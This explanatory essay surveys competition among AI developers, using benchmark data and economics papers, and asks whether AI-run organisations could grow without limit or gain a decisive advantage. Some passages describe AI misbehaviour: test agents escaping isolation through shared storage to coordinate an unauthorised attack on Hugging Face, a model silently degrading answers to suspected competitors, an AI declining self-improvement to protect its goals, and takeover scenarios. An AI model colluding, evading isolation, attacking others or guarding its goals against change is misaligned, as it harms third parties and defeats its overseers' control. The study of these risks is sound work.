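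A company can also lead because it released a model more recently. Suppose two companies improve at the same speed and each releases a model every six months, three months apart. Each will lead for three months at a time, although neither is better. The top score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so Fable 5.2's five-point margin over GPT-6 Astra equalled about four months of progress. OpenAI closed the gap in eight days, presumably because it already had the next model nearly ready.

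### How Google and Meta fared

Google lost its early advantage but recovered. According to *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025), Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.1 within a month of its release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly declared a "code red", and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. A year later Google was near the top again. Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to take first place on the Artificial Analysis index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

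The replacement effect may have contributed to Google's slow start, because a chatbot that answers questions directly threatens the search advertising that earns Google most of its money. Nobody seems to have measured the effect here as Igami did for disk drives. Google had the resources to start late and still compete. Its revenue passed $400 billion a year in early 2026, and it designs its own AI chips.

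Meta is also rich, but its models have not caught up with the leading ones. On Epoch's figures, the leading models had passed Llama 3.1's score about one month before its release in July 2024. The gap was seven months for Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and six months for Muse Spark 1.2 in August 2026. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis scored Meta's Muse Wonder at 44 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, though it had not scored the stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. Meta has had more success with low prices. Its Muse Ember scored 36 at about a fiftieth of Muse Wonder's cost per task.

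Computing hardware doesn't guarantee a lead either. Epoch's estimates suggest that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used nearly eight times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored three points higher. Epoch labels both estimates speculative, but even if they were far off, the extra compute would have brought Grok 4 little benefit.

### Money, customers and deals

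Companies still need a great deal of money to compete at all. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion a quarter within a year. Its filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, or about 13 years' revenue at the latest rate. Few suppliers would accept commitments of that size from a company with no customers.

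Commitments on this scale are also a risk. If a rival takes half of Anthropic's customers, Anthropic may still have to pay for data centres it no longer needs. Its revenue growth had already slowed from about 144% in one quarter to 47% in the next. Under the growth rule, proportional growth falls with size when k is below 1. The slowdown fits that pattern, but two quarters are far too few to estimate k, and any company would struggle to keep more than doubling its revenue every three months.

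Customers can become tied to a model because they have learned to use it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, model a company that builds a product on an incumbent's AI model and can later switch to an entrant's. Suppose adapting an unfamiliar model costs 100, and experience lowers the cost of adapting the incumbent's next version to 60. If the two models are priced the same, the company stays. But if the incumbent has published tools and methods that also work with other models, adapting the entrant's model might cost only 50, and the company would leave.

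The incumbent's best response depends on how much its customers learn:

- If they learn little, it should publish everything, charge a high fee and let them go.
- If they learn more, it should keep the fee high but publish less, so that rival models stay expensive to adapt.
- If they learn a great deal, it should lower the fee and can publish more again, because their experience is enough to keep them.

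A law that requires full openness can therefore backfire, because an incumbent that would have charged a low fee to build up its customers' experience may give up on keeping them and charge a high fee instead. Experience ties customers to the incumbent less if it also applies to other models. Some companies also avoid depending on one supplier. The coding tool Cursor, for example, combines models from several developers.

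Large companies can also gain a start-up's technology and key staff without buying the company. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, left Google in 2021 and co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI. In 2024 Google paid to license its technology and hired him back. Microsoft made a similar deal that year with the start-up Inflection and hired most of its staff. Both start-ups survived but lost the people most likely to make them serious rivals. These deals resemble the tactics that Lemley and Wansley describe, though both start-ups may have been too short of money to compete seriously anyway.

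A developer can also restrict what customers do with its models. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski criticises an Anthropic policy under which its AI could give worse answers, without saying so, to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after complaints. Konwinski believes it is becoming harder for outsiders to develop frontier models, because a new one costs billions of dollars and universities can't afford the hardware. He wants a well-funded public research centre as an alternative, but he doesn't expect it to match the largest companies' budgets.

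### Whether an early lead becomes unassailable

Some legal scholars, including Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, have argued that AI may be a natural monopoly, which is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay for the *Minnesota Law Review*, set out the argument before disputing it:

1. The leading companies raise so much money for training that rivals don't dare to follow.
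2. Answering a question costs little once a model exists, so they can offer it cheaply or for free and attract a huge number of users.
3. Those users provide data that makes the next model better, which attracts more users.
4. The process repeats until a small early lead is impossible to overcome.

Goldstein and Salib respond to the first step by arguing that training a model as good as last year's is cheap. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which was much better and cost just over $5 million to train. Epoch has estimated that the cost of reaching a given level halves every eight months. At that rate, the cost of matching GPT-4 would have fallen to about $16 million in the 21 months between the two models, so V3 cost less than the trend implied. The $5 million excludes the research needed to design V3, but others can now copy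 the result without repeating all of it.

Diminishing returns also help followers. Performance rises with training compute according to a power law, so large increases in compute bring only modest gains. If performance were proportional to compute to the power 0.1, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach 79% of its performance. Similarly, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more*, running Fable 5 through the Artificial Analysis tests cost twice as much as running its predecessor, for a score 5.7% higher.

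They also think training costs are small relative to the market. They compare $1 billion to train a model with $5 billion a year to run it and more than $10 billion in revenue. The costs have grown since then, but so has revenue.

Goldstein and Salib reply to the third step that users' data no longer matters much. Developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. The scarce input is a good supply of problems and simulated workplaces, which engineers can build without users. Training on users' reactions can even do harm, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became too eager to please. Goldstein and Salib accept that data from real work could matter again if models have to learn jobs that are hard to simulate, such as an electrician's.

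Customers also want different things. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 beat Gemini 4 Carbon on a coding benchmark, 69.9% to 61.2%, but lost on business workflows, 51.4% to 53.9%. A week later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Several companies can survive when each model is best at something, even if one company leads overall.

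The essay makes a good case that no AI company will be able to charge monopoly prices for long. That doesn't settle whether one could gain a dangerous amount of power, because a six-month-old model is a good substitute for some purposes and useless for others. A firm that translates manuals may not notice the difference. But PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. An attacker who had such a model first could exploit the flaws before anyone fixed them, while one who got it six months later might be too late. OpenAI limits the model to approved security customers.

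Companies can also be powerful without large profit margins. Goldstein and Salib imagine that in 2045, four AI companies have automated about 6% of the economy. Each takes in $10 trillion a year, but competition keeps its profit margin to 1%. Such companies would have little power over prices, yet governments might find it very hard to do without them.

Their analysis covers only companies that develop AI models. The markets for advanced chips and for the machines that make them are more concentrated, so a supplier in one of those markets might end up with the power and profits even if developers compete fiercely.

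### How followers keep up

The cost of using AI is falling even faster than Goldstein and Salib estimate for training. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025, and about a 750th of that less than 18 months later.

A follower can nearly match a leader's earlier model with far less compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scored within a point of GPT-5, then eight months old, and Epoch estimates that V4-Pro's training took about a seventh as much compute. V4-Pro is also open-weight, which means anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. That makes it harder for a leader to charge for abilities that open-weight models already have.

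Open-weight models have not been closing the gap, however. The table uses Epoch's scores to show how long ago the leading models had passed each one's score when it came out:

| Open-weight model | Developer | Released | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Alibaba | July 2025 | 3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 7 |
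| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | April 2026 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | June 2026 | 7 |

These figures could easily be wrong by two months, because the scores are uncertain by two or three points. Still, a follower that stays about six months behind is keeping pace without catching up. Falling costs help the leaders too, since they can spend the savings on a larger model.

Open-weight models also depend on companies choosing to release them, and companies can stop doing so. Xu and colleagues point out that Meta published the weights of its Llama models until 2025 but kept those of Muse Spark to itself in 2026. But people have published more than 150,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, and Alibaba can't take back copies that others have already downloaded.

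Some followers use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026), an unnamed American official considers this the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers describe it as one factor among several. Leaders try to prevent distillation. Fable 5, for example, has filters that pass suspicious requests to an older model. Distillation can help a follower approach the leader, but it's less useful for overtaking, because the follower is learning from a model that already exists.

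People also carry knowledge between companies. A company can own its model's parameters and its data centres, but researchers who leave still remember what worked. A group that left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, and Anthropic took the lead on Epoch's index three years later.

### Whether small newcomers can still enter

The best-documented recent attempt is Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, founded in 2025. Its first models in Epoch's data came out in July 2026, and the better of the two, Inkling-Small, was about nine months behind the frontier. In November it released Inkling 2 Mini, a looped transformer, which is an unusual design that passes text through the same layers several times instead of adding more. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it a score of 20, far below Fable 5.2's 65, but no model that used as few parameters at a time had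 scored higher. A new method has therefore let a young company lead in efficiency, but not in overall ability.

None of the companies that have led Epoch's index is younger than Anthropic. This is limited evidence that the market is closed to newcomers, because Anthropic needed about three years to take the lead. On the same schedule, a laboratory founded in early 2025 would take the lead in 2028. Some new laboratories also want to replace language models instead of improving them. Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 to start a company, is working on systems that learn to predict how the physical world behaves. An index built for language models might not show such a company's progress until it had a product.

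xAI got closer, and faster. It started in 2023, and by July 2025 Grok 4 was within a point of the leader. But Musk was already one of the richest people in the world, so xAI is hardly evidence that a small group with a good idea can do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic, too, needed money from much larger companies. OpenAI's investors include Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Goldstein and Salib reply that new companies always get their capital from earlier successes, and that Microsoft does not control OpenAI and often quarrels with it. Even so, a newcomer that threatened all of the largest technology companies at once might have found it much harder to raise the money.

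Very few companies compete at the frontier, but they compete intensely. This benefits customers and makes it harder for any one company to dominate. It gives much less protection against a group of leaders that agree with each other, or against a government that can put pressure on all of them at once.

### Companies that use AI

AI could change the size of the companies that use it, which far outnumber those that develop it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect AI to make firms larger on average, because it lets a head office collect and use knowledge that only local managers used to have. They cite earlier computer systems that also gave head offices such knowledge. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used software to tell each shop when to bake, which varieties to make and when to give out free samples. From 1987 Walmart linked its stores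 by satellite to headquarters, where managers decided what each store would stock.

American retailing became much more concentrated between 1982 and 2017, as the share of consumers' spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half to about a quarter. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also review studies of other industries, which found that firms that spend heavily on information technology grow larger, mostly in sales rather than staff, and that large investments in software predict later gains in market share.

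It is hard to tell from this how much the technology itself contributed. A well-managed company may both buy better software and win more customers, and Walmart had other advantages, such as its bargaining power over suppliers. Most of the evidence also predates modern AI. In a more recent experiment, Anthropic had a language model run a small shop. The model made some very bad decisions and failed to earn a profit.

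*Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) measured American firms' investment in AI by the number of employees with AI skills. Firms that invested more grew faster in sales, employment and market value, mainly by creating new products. The growth came mostly from firms that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated.

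Age seems to have the opposite effect from size. McElheran and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, used Census Bureau data on manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. They found that adopting AI lowered productivity at first, with losses concentrated among older businesses. About a third of the older factories' losses came from abandoning management practices that had worked before. Early adopters that survived went on to grow faster. The older businesses' losses fit Hannan and Freeman's idea that an organisation's reliable routines make it hard to change.

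Many large firms are also old, so AI could both help and hinder them. Their money and data would let them do more with it, but their routines would make the first years more expensive. Both studies use data from before ChatGPT, when a company usually had to hire specialists to build or install an AI system. A small firm can now rent a frontier model and pay only for what it uses, which may remove part of large firms' advantage.

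## Whether an AI organisation would escape the limits on large firms

Companies that use AI today still employ people, and many of the limits on a company's growth come from its people. Employees' goals often differ from their employer's, and employees misunderstand instructions and sometimes take much of what they have learned to a rival. If AI systems did all the work, including the management, some of these limits might disappear.

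Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the parts of an AI system, unlike human workers, need not have preferences of their own. An organisation with perfectly loyal parts would avoid much of the waste that comes from conflicts of interest, and would have no unhappy employees for rivals to hire or bribe. Bostrom thought it would gain this advantage only once AI had replaced the people, because a project run by humans would still have these problems.

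Even if its AI workers were perfectly loyal, an AI organisation's secrets could still be stolen. A thief who copied the model's parameters would have a copy of the whole workforce, whereas a researcher who changes jobs takes only part of what a company knows.

### Workers that want the same thing

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2019) makes a similar argument in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* about AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do any mental work a person can). People with different goals have reasons to hide what they know. Suppose a supplier can make a part for $4, and a customer could use it to earn $7. The supplier charges $10, because most of its customers will pay that much. This customer doesn't buy, so the two lose the $3 they could have shared. The customer could say that the part is worth only $7 to it, but the supplier has no reason to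 believe this, since every customer would say the same. Two copies of an AI with the same goal could tell each other the truth.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that conflicts of interest are only part of the problem. In the large companies where he had worked, the difficulty was that the company's plan was too large and complex for him to understand easily, not that he had different goals. Even perfectly loyal workers would have to learn the plan, and explaining it to them might take a lot of work.

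Dai answered with an idea from Robin Hanson's *Whence Scale Diseconomies?*, which compares a dozen separate firms with one firm that has a dozen divisions, each with its own accounts and a manager whose pay depends on its results. Such a firm would rely on the selective intervention that Williamson thought unworkable, because owners can't reliably promise not to interfere. Data on profits suggest that the largest firms are usually too big, so something does seem to prevent this arrangement. Hanson suspects that chief executives don't want to leave their divisions alone, because they would have little to do and might deserve less pay than the managers below them.

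Both explanations depend on people having interests of their own. A head office that shared its divisions' goals would gain nothing by cheating them or by looking busy. Dai therefore thinks the effort of explaining plans wouldn't stop a firm of AI copies from growing, because the firm could leave a division alone whenever coordination wasn't worth the trouble.

Shah then raised the concern that if each division became a monopoly in its field, the firm would have no alternative to a bad one. Dai replied that the firm could still keep separate accounts and close a division whose losses outweighed its benefits to the other divisions, though he admitted that those benefits might be hard to judge. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest were probably a bigger problem than the others, but he wasn't sure that the divisions would become monopolies.

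Mises's argument about prices supports Shah's worry. Loyal copies could honestly report everything they knew, but a firm that owned the whole economy would still have no market prices to compare its costs with.

### Keeping the copies loyal

Copies of an AI may start with the same goals and then change as they gain experience. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests a way to prevent this in emulations, which are software models of individual human brains. An organisation could test one emulation's loyalty thoroughly, save it, and make as many copies as it needed. After a short period of work, it would delete each copy and replace it with a fresh one.

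Suppose a copy's goals have a 0.1% chance of changing on each day of work. After a year without resets, about 306 out of 1,000 copies would have changed. With daily resets, about one would have changed on any given day. The organisation could also save an emulation at its most alert and use only copies from that moment, so none of its workers would ever be tired.

Shulman calls a group of emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims a superorganism, and he expects competition to favour such groups. A government could staff its army, police and civil service with copies it trusted, which would solve the emperor's problem of trusting a distant governor. Deterrence might also fail. A population of ordinary individuals wouldn't start a war that killed 90% of them, but a superorganism might if it could replace the dead copies afterwards.

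However, resets erase whatever the previous copy learned. Shulman proposes saving a new version after useful training. Hanson doubts this would be enough. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argues that copies that adapt to different jobs may be hard to merge again, and that the copy with the best average performance may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Dai thinks this is a bigger problem for emulations than for other AI, which could probably specialise without changing its goals.

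Hanson also argues that shared goals don't guarantee coordination. Dai could not find where Hanson explained what else is needed, but the experiments on teams suggest that members also need confidence in what the others will do. Large groups of students lacked that confidence in the number game, and the Avalon agents lost some of it during training. Hanson adds that property, contracts and trade already provide many of the benefits of coordination at low cost, so shared goals may make organisations only somewhat larger.

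The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic about merging. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, he imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with AI copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A central copy would absorb what all the others learned. Copies that understood each other this well might avoid most of the control loss in Williamson's model. But Patel gives his essay only a 25% chance of being roughly right, and the scenario depends on the kind of merging that Hanson doubts.

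AI workers can also be loyal to one another without serving their owner. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares an AI's instructions to a contract that can't cover every situation. The designer also can't be sure what the system has learned to pursue. Patel expects the problem to be worse at the top of the firm, where the AI chief executive would know everything and the shareholders would know almost nothing.

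*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) describes an example from July 2026. About 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test were supposed to work in isolation, but they found some shared storage, turned it into a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 of them then took part in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They cooperated well enough to launch the attack, but based their plans on false beliefs about how the test would grade them.

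This kind of disloyalty limits the power of people who own AI, since they may not dare to run a huge workforce they can't control, but it doesn't limit an AI system that pursues its own goals.

### How well copies would have to coordinate

Imas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, model two kinds of improvement in AI. Greater competence raises output per worker by the same proportion whatever the firm's size. Better coordination changes how output per worker varies with size. In their main example, output per worker in a firm with m workers is

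$$\frac{F}{m}=L\,e^{1.75m/(1+m)}\,(1+m)^{c-1}$$

where L is competence and c is the ability to coordinate. The middle term represents the benefit of dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term represents the cost of coordination when c is below 1. Output per worker is highest when

$$m=\frac{1.75}{1-c}-1$$

Competence doesn't appear in this formula. Making every worker ten times as skilled therefore leaves the best size unchanged, while better coordination can raise it enormously:

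| Coordination (c) | Best size | Output per worker lost at ten times the best size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 27% |
| 0.95 | 34 | 7% |
| 0.99 | 174 | 1% |
| 1 or more | No limit | |

The last column matters because large firms have other advantages. If being ten times too large reduces output by only 1%, a slightly better deal from suppliers would make up for it. Coordination may therefore stop limiting firms' size in practice before c reaches 1.

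A very large firm's total output is roughly proportional to its size raised to the power c. If the firm reinvests that output, c plays the same role as k in the growth rule. Ord's estimates would put c at about 0.5 for swarms of agents working on a single problem. Imas and colleagues say today's agents still coordinate poorly, and they leave open whether c will ever exceed 1 for AI.

If it does, Imas and colleagues find that a single giant AI firm takes over nearly all production in a large enough market. In a small market, demand runs out before the AI firm can benefit much from its size, and human firms can survive. They describe the formula in their example as somewhat ad hoc, though they prove the result about giant firms under more general assumptions. They present these outcomes as scenarios, not forecasts.

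Their model leaves out the possibility that AI will also make it cheaper to deal with other firms. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents might read each other's source code before making a deal, which would let them make promises that people can't. By Coase's reasoning, firms will then grow only if their internal costs fall even further. Patel expects this to happen, because a copy could send its exact thoughts to another copy. But if AI agents from different firms could trust each other almost as well as copies can, firms would have much less reason to merge.

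### Knowledge that stays local

Friedrich Hayek's "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) gives a different reason why central control should fail, which is that much of the knowledge a planning board would need to run an economy is scattered among people on the spot. A shipper may know which boat is about to leave half empty, for example, but the boat would be gone by the time the board found out. Hayek concluded that the people who have this knowledge should make the decisions. He was arguing against economists such as Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who thought a planning board could run an economy efficiently by setting prices and production targets.

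Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model the argument with a head office and two local managers, who might each run a café, for example. A manager can put effort into learning what her customers like, but no contract can specify how much. She tries harder if she owns the café, because she could still earn something from it if she fell out with head office.

As long as a café manager can't pass on what she knows about what to bake, it is better for her to own the ovens than for head office to own them. The ovens are useless without someone who has that knowledge, so owning them gives head office no extra reason to invest, while the manager loses some of hers. AI can change this by learning what she knows from sales records, conversations and past decisions. Once head office can store and copy that knowledge, it can also benefit from coordinating its cafés.

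Let λ be the number of times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when head office coordinates both cafés. Let α, her local autonomy, be the share of her effort's value that she could obtain without head office. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the earnings using the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the parties could join. Apart from a part that is the same in both cases, the manager's reward for a little more effort is proportional to

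$$\frac{\lambda}{6}\ \text{if head office owns the cafés},\qquad \frac{1}{6}+\frac{\alpha}{2}\ \text{if the managers do}$$

Multiplying both by six shows that central ownership gives the stronger incentive when

$$\lambda>1+3\alpha$$

For central ownership to be better, coordination has to make a manager's effort more than 1.6 times as valuable if she could get 20% of the value alone, and more than four times as valuable if she could get all of it alone. If she could get nothing alone, any gain from coordination is enough. Central ownership can still be better below these thresholds, because it also gives head office more reason to invest.

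Head office must also have time to think about what it knows. With N cafés, of which it can handle only K, the condition becomes

$$\lambda>\frac{N}{K}\left(1+\frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

Suppose there are ten cafés and α is still 20%. If the head office can handle all ten, λ must be above 1.24, but if it can handle only two, λ must be above 6.2. AI makes centralisation more attractive both by raising K and by making knowledge easier to transfer.

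The model explains large chains better than a single firm that owns everything. Two cafés with the same brand may gain a great deal from coordination, while a café and a shipyard would gain almost nothing. The model also assumes that local managers need a personal reward to work hard. AI managers that shared head office's goals would work just as hard without one, which would remove the model's main reason for local ownership.

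Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe several forces that could still favour local control:

- AI may do badly in rare situations for which it has little data, and people may remain better at reading faces and voices.
- Signals take time to travel. A rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth, and a drone in combat may have only milliseconds to react.
- Laws on mergers, privacy and professional licences can keep decisions apart, and people may insist on a human judge or pilot even if a machine is better.
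- Fast local reactions may be especially valuable in periods of turbulence or innovation.

They expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy. But they note that knowledge can also move in the other direction. If a café owner can pay for the kind of analysis that only a chain's head office used to have, she may have less reason to join the chain.

### When an AI becomes set in its ways

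Replacing people with AI wouldn't necessarily remove organisational inertia. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that neural networks can gradually lose the ability to learn. In one experiment, they trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, which was about the accuracy of a much simpler linear model. The researchers could keep a network learning by continually resetting a few of its least-used units to random values.

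This is a weaker limit than the inertia of an old company, because an AI developer can train a new network from scratch, while a company can't erase its employees' habits and start again. The problem matters most for systems that have to learn continually, as an AI that ran an organisation for decades might.

Uniformity may be harder to fix. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of one agent will make the same mistakes, which won't cancel out across a firm or an economy. Their example is the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading probably worsened a fall that cut the value of shares by about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Using different models only partly helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

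An AI might also have a reason not to improve itself. Peter Salib argued in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a more capable successor would pose the same danger to an AI that AI poses to people. If the AI couldn't make the successor share its goals, building it might mean losing everything the AI wanted.

Suppose the AI values its present position at 100, a successor that shares its goals at 150, and one that doesn't at 0. It should build a successor only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the successor will share its goals. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a rival will build a stronger system first, which would leave the AI with 20. Waiting is then worth 60 on average, and the AI should go ahead if its chance of success is above 40%. Competition can overcome the reason to wait, as it can when an incumbent firm is deciding about a new product. The AI could also add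 hardware or make its software run faster without changing its goals, so its caution would slow only some kinds of growth.

### Internal rivals and copied entrants

A leader that knew about these weaknesses could try to create competition within itself. It might run hundreds of teams with different methods, give more computing power to those that did well, and close the rest. Patel suggests that an AI firm could also copy its most successful teams whole. Human companies can't do this, which may be one reason why offshoots of the best ones don't make up most of the economy.

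This would be a strong defence against entrants that win by trying more ideas. Suppose 190 entrants each try one business model, and the leader tries 1,000. If every attempt has the same chance of being the best, the leader wins 84% of the time. But if the leader's teams are so alike that they amount to two independent attempts, it wins about 1% of the time. The experiments with debating copies suggest that such overlap can be severe, although those copies were answering fixed questions and nobody had told them to try different approaches.

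Making the teams more varied could make them harder to control. Teams that differ only in their methods may still share blind spots, but giving them different goals would bring back the conflicts of interest that using copies was supposed to remove. The leader also has to judge which team has done best. Customers spend their own money when they choose between independent firms, but a head office may choose the team that does best on internal tests, even if those tests no longer reflect what customers want. Patel gives this as a reason why one giant firm might not take over the whole economy. Even a giant firm would need market profits and losses to learn when its plans were wrong.

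The leader could instead wait for entrants to find good ideas and then copy them. Suppose an entrant spends $10 million on a product that earns $1 million a month until somebody copies it. If copying takes two years, the entrant makes $14 million. If a leader with unlimited skilled AI workers can copy the product in three months, the entrant would lose $7 million, so it may never start. The leader could therefore discourage competition without buying or suing anyone.

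But fast copying also works against the leader if rivals have similar AI. Patel expects the advantage to shift towards things harder to copy, such as private data and intellectual property. In his example, General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers, or their AI equivalents, but would still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the driving records used to train it. A leader is safest if it can copy whatever its rivals produce while keeping something of its own out of their reach.

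### Corporations as a test case

In her article for AI Impacts, Katja Grace tests the usual argument for AI risk by applying it to corporations. Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they can do things that no individual could. By the same reasoning, they should take control of the future from humanity, yet most people consider them a manageable problem. Grace accepts that there may be good reasons for this, such as corporations being made of humans or not being smart or coherent enough. But anyone making the argument about AI then has to include those reasons and show that they don't apply to AI.

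Some limits on large firms come from their reliance on human workers, and an AI organisation might escape these. Walmart, the largest private employer, has about two million staff, or one in every 4,000 people alive. An AI organisation could have as many workers as its hardware could run. Corporate employees can also refuse an order or report a crime, while copies of an AI that shared the organisation's goals would have no reason to. A corporation's safe record is therefore weak evidence that an organisation without these restraints would be safe. It is stronger evidence about AI systems that still depend on human staff, or whose copies coordinate badly.

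Grace also doubts that intelligence is enough to gain power. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and points out that AI systems might have no property, no votes and little trust from people. Lacking these could seriously limit an AI that acted alone, but a company or government that used AI would already have property and legal authority.

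Hanson thinks, as he writes in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, that people who fear a single dominant AI are repeating the mistake of Marx and Engels, who expected capitalism to produce a few giant monopolies. Firms gain from making things themselves mainly when the work needs tight coordination with their central decisions, or when contracts with outsiders are hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. This is a good warning against assuming that giant firms will form easily, but much of the evidence comes from firms with human workers.

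The law might still limit a company's growth even if every internal limit failed. In his exchange with Dai, Shah expected existing institutions to keep restraining companies, and worried more about a government that gained power over its own citizens. Dai replied that American law, as he understood it, forbids mergers that reduce competition, so it might not stop monopolies in different industries from merging. Shah guessed courts would follow the spirit of the law, but wanted to ask a lawyer.

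Dai also thought that competition between countries would weaken such laws. If one country let a single AI run its economy and grew much faster, others might feel forced to follow. He compared this to the period when the Soviet economy seemed likely to overtake the West and many people in the West favoured central planning. He recognised that the example also counts against him, because the theory that central planning would do better turned out to be wrong. Shah agreed that the threat of war could push countries to centralise, but pointed out that a less efficient country doesn't disappear just because another grows faster. Dai replied that such a country would still lose influence as its share of the world's resources shrank.

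## Models of whether a lead in AI widens

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that a single AI project could become able to take over the world even if progress is gradual. Many people had expected gradual progress to shrink the leader's advantage, because several other projects would always be close behind. Kokotajlo supposed that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, and put the chance of a single project gaining this ability in that scenario at 30% or more.

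Kokotajlo noted that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about ten years, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. So a 30-year lead in the industrial era would have been enough to dominate. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between three years and about four months, and he thought leads of around a year were normal in technology.

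### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

A project can get that far ahead without producing more ideas than everyone else combined. In Kokotajlo's model, each project publishes some ideas, which everyone can use, and hoards the rest. If the world publishes 1,000 ideas a year, the leader hoards 50 and the runner-up hoards 40, the leader's lead over the runner-up grows by ten ideas a year, even though the leader does less than 5% of the research.

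Critics replied that a company that keeps its best technology to itself earns less than one that sells it, so it can buy less compute. Kokotajlo pointed out that DeepMind had lost money for years while its parent company covered the losses. But if AI made the economy grow very fast, a backer rich enough to fund the leading project one year might be poor by comparison three years later. A company could avoid losing some of this revenue by selling a service without revealing how it works, as Google does with search. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom supporters of the gradual view often cited, accepted that a major country might pull ahead in this way, but not that a company might.

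Kokotajlo later found a more serious flaw himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a leader has 100 more ideas than its rival, and the rival gains 100 a year, the leader is a year ahead. If the rival's pace then rises tenfold, the same 100 ideas put the leader only about five weeks ahead.

If each project relies entirely on its own secret research, the leader's lead, measured in time, doesn't shrink. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of progress comes from public discoveries, it's as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the time between them shrinks a lot. Keeping a three-year lead would then be almost as hard as it would have been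 in the twentieth century to stretch a three-year lead to 30 years.

He concluded that his original argument was wrong, but thought its conclusion might still be right in some cases. He guessed that a single company doing 30% of the important research when progress began to speed up would probably get far enough ahead.

### Two blocs and three gaps

Kokotajlo's model leaves out most of the economy. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two rival blocs, each a country or an alliance. A bloc has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback keeps widening its lead until the other bloc can't restore the balance.

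The model tracks how far the leader is ahead in technology (x), in how widely it uses AI (z), and in hardware (h). Each gap is a natural logarithm, so 0 means that the blocs are equal and 1 means that the leader has 2.7 times as much. Once any initial head start has faded, the gaps change as follows:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\lambda_x x+\beta\min(z,h)$$

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=\rho x+\lambda_z z-\tau\max(z-h,0)$$

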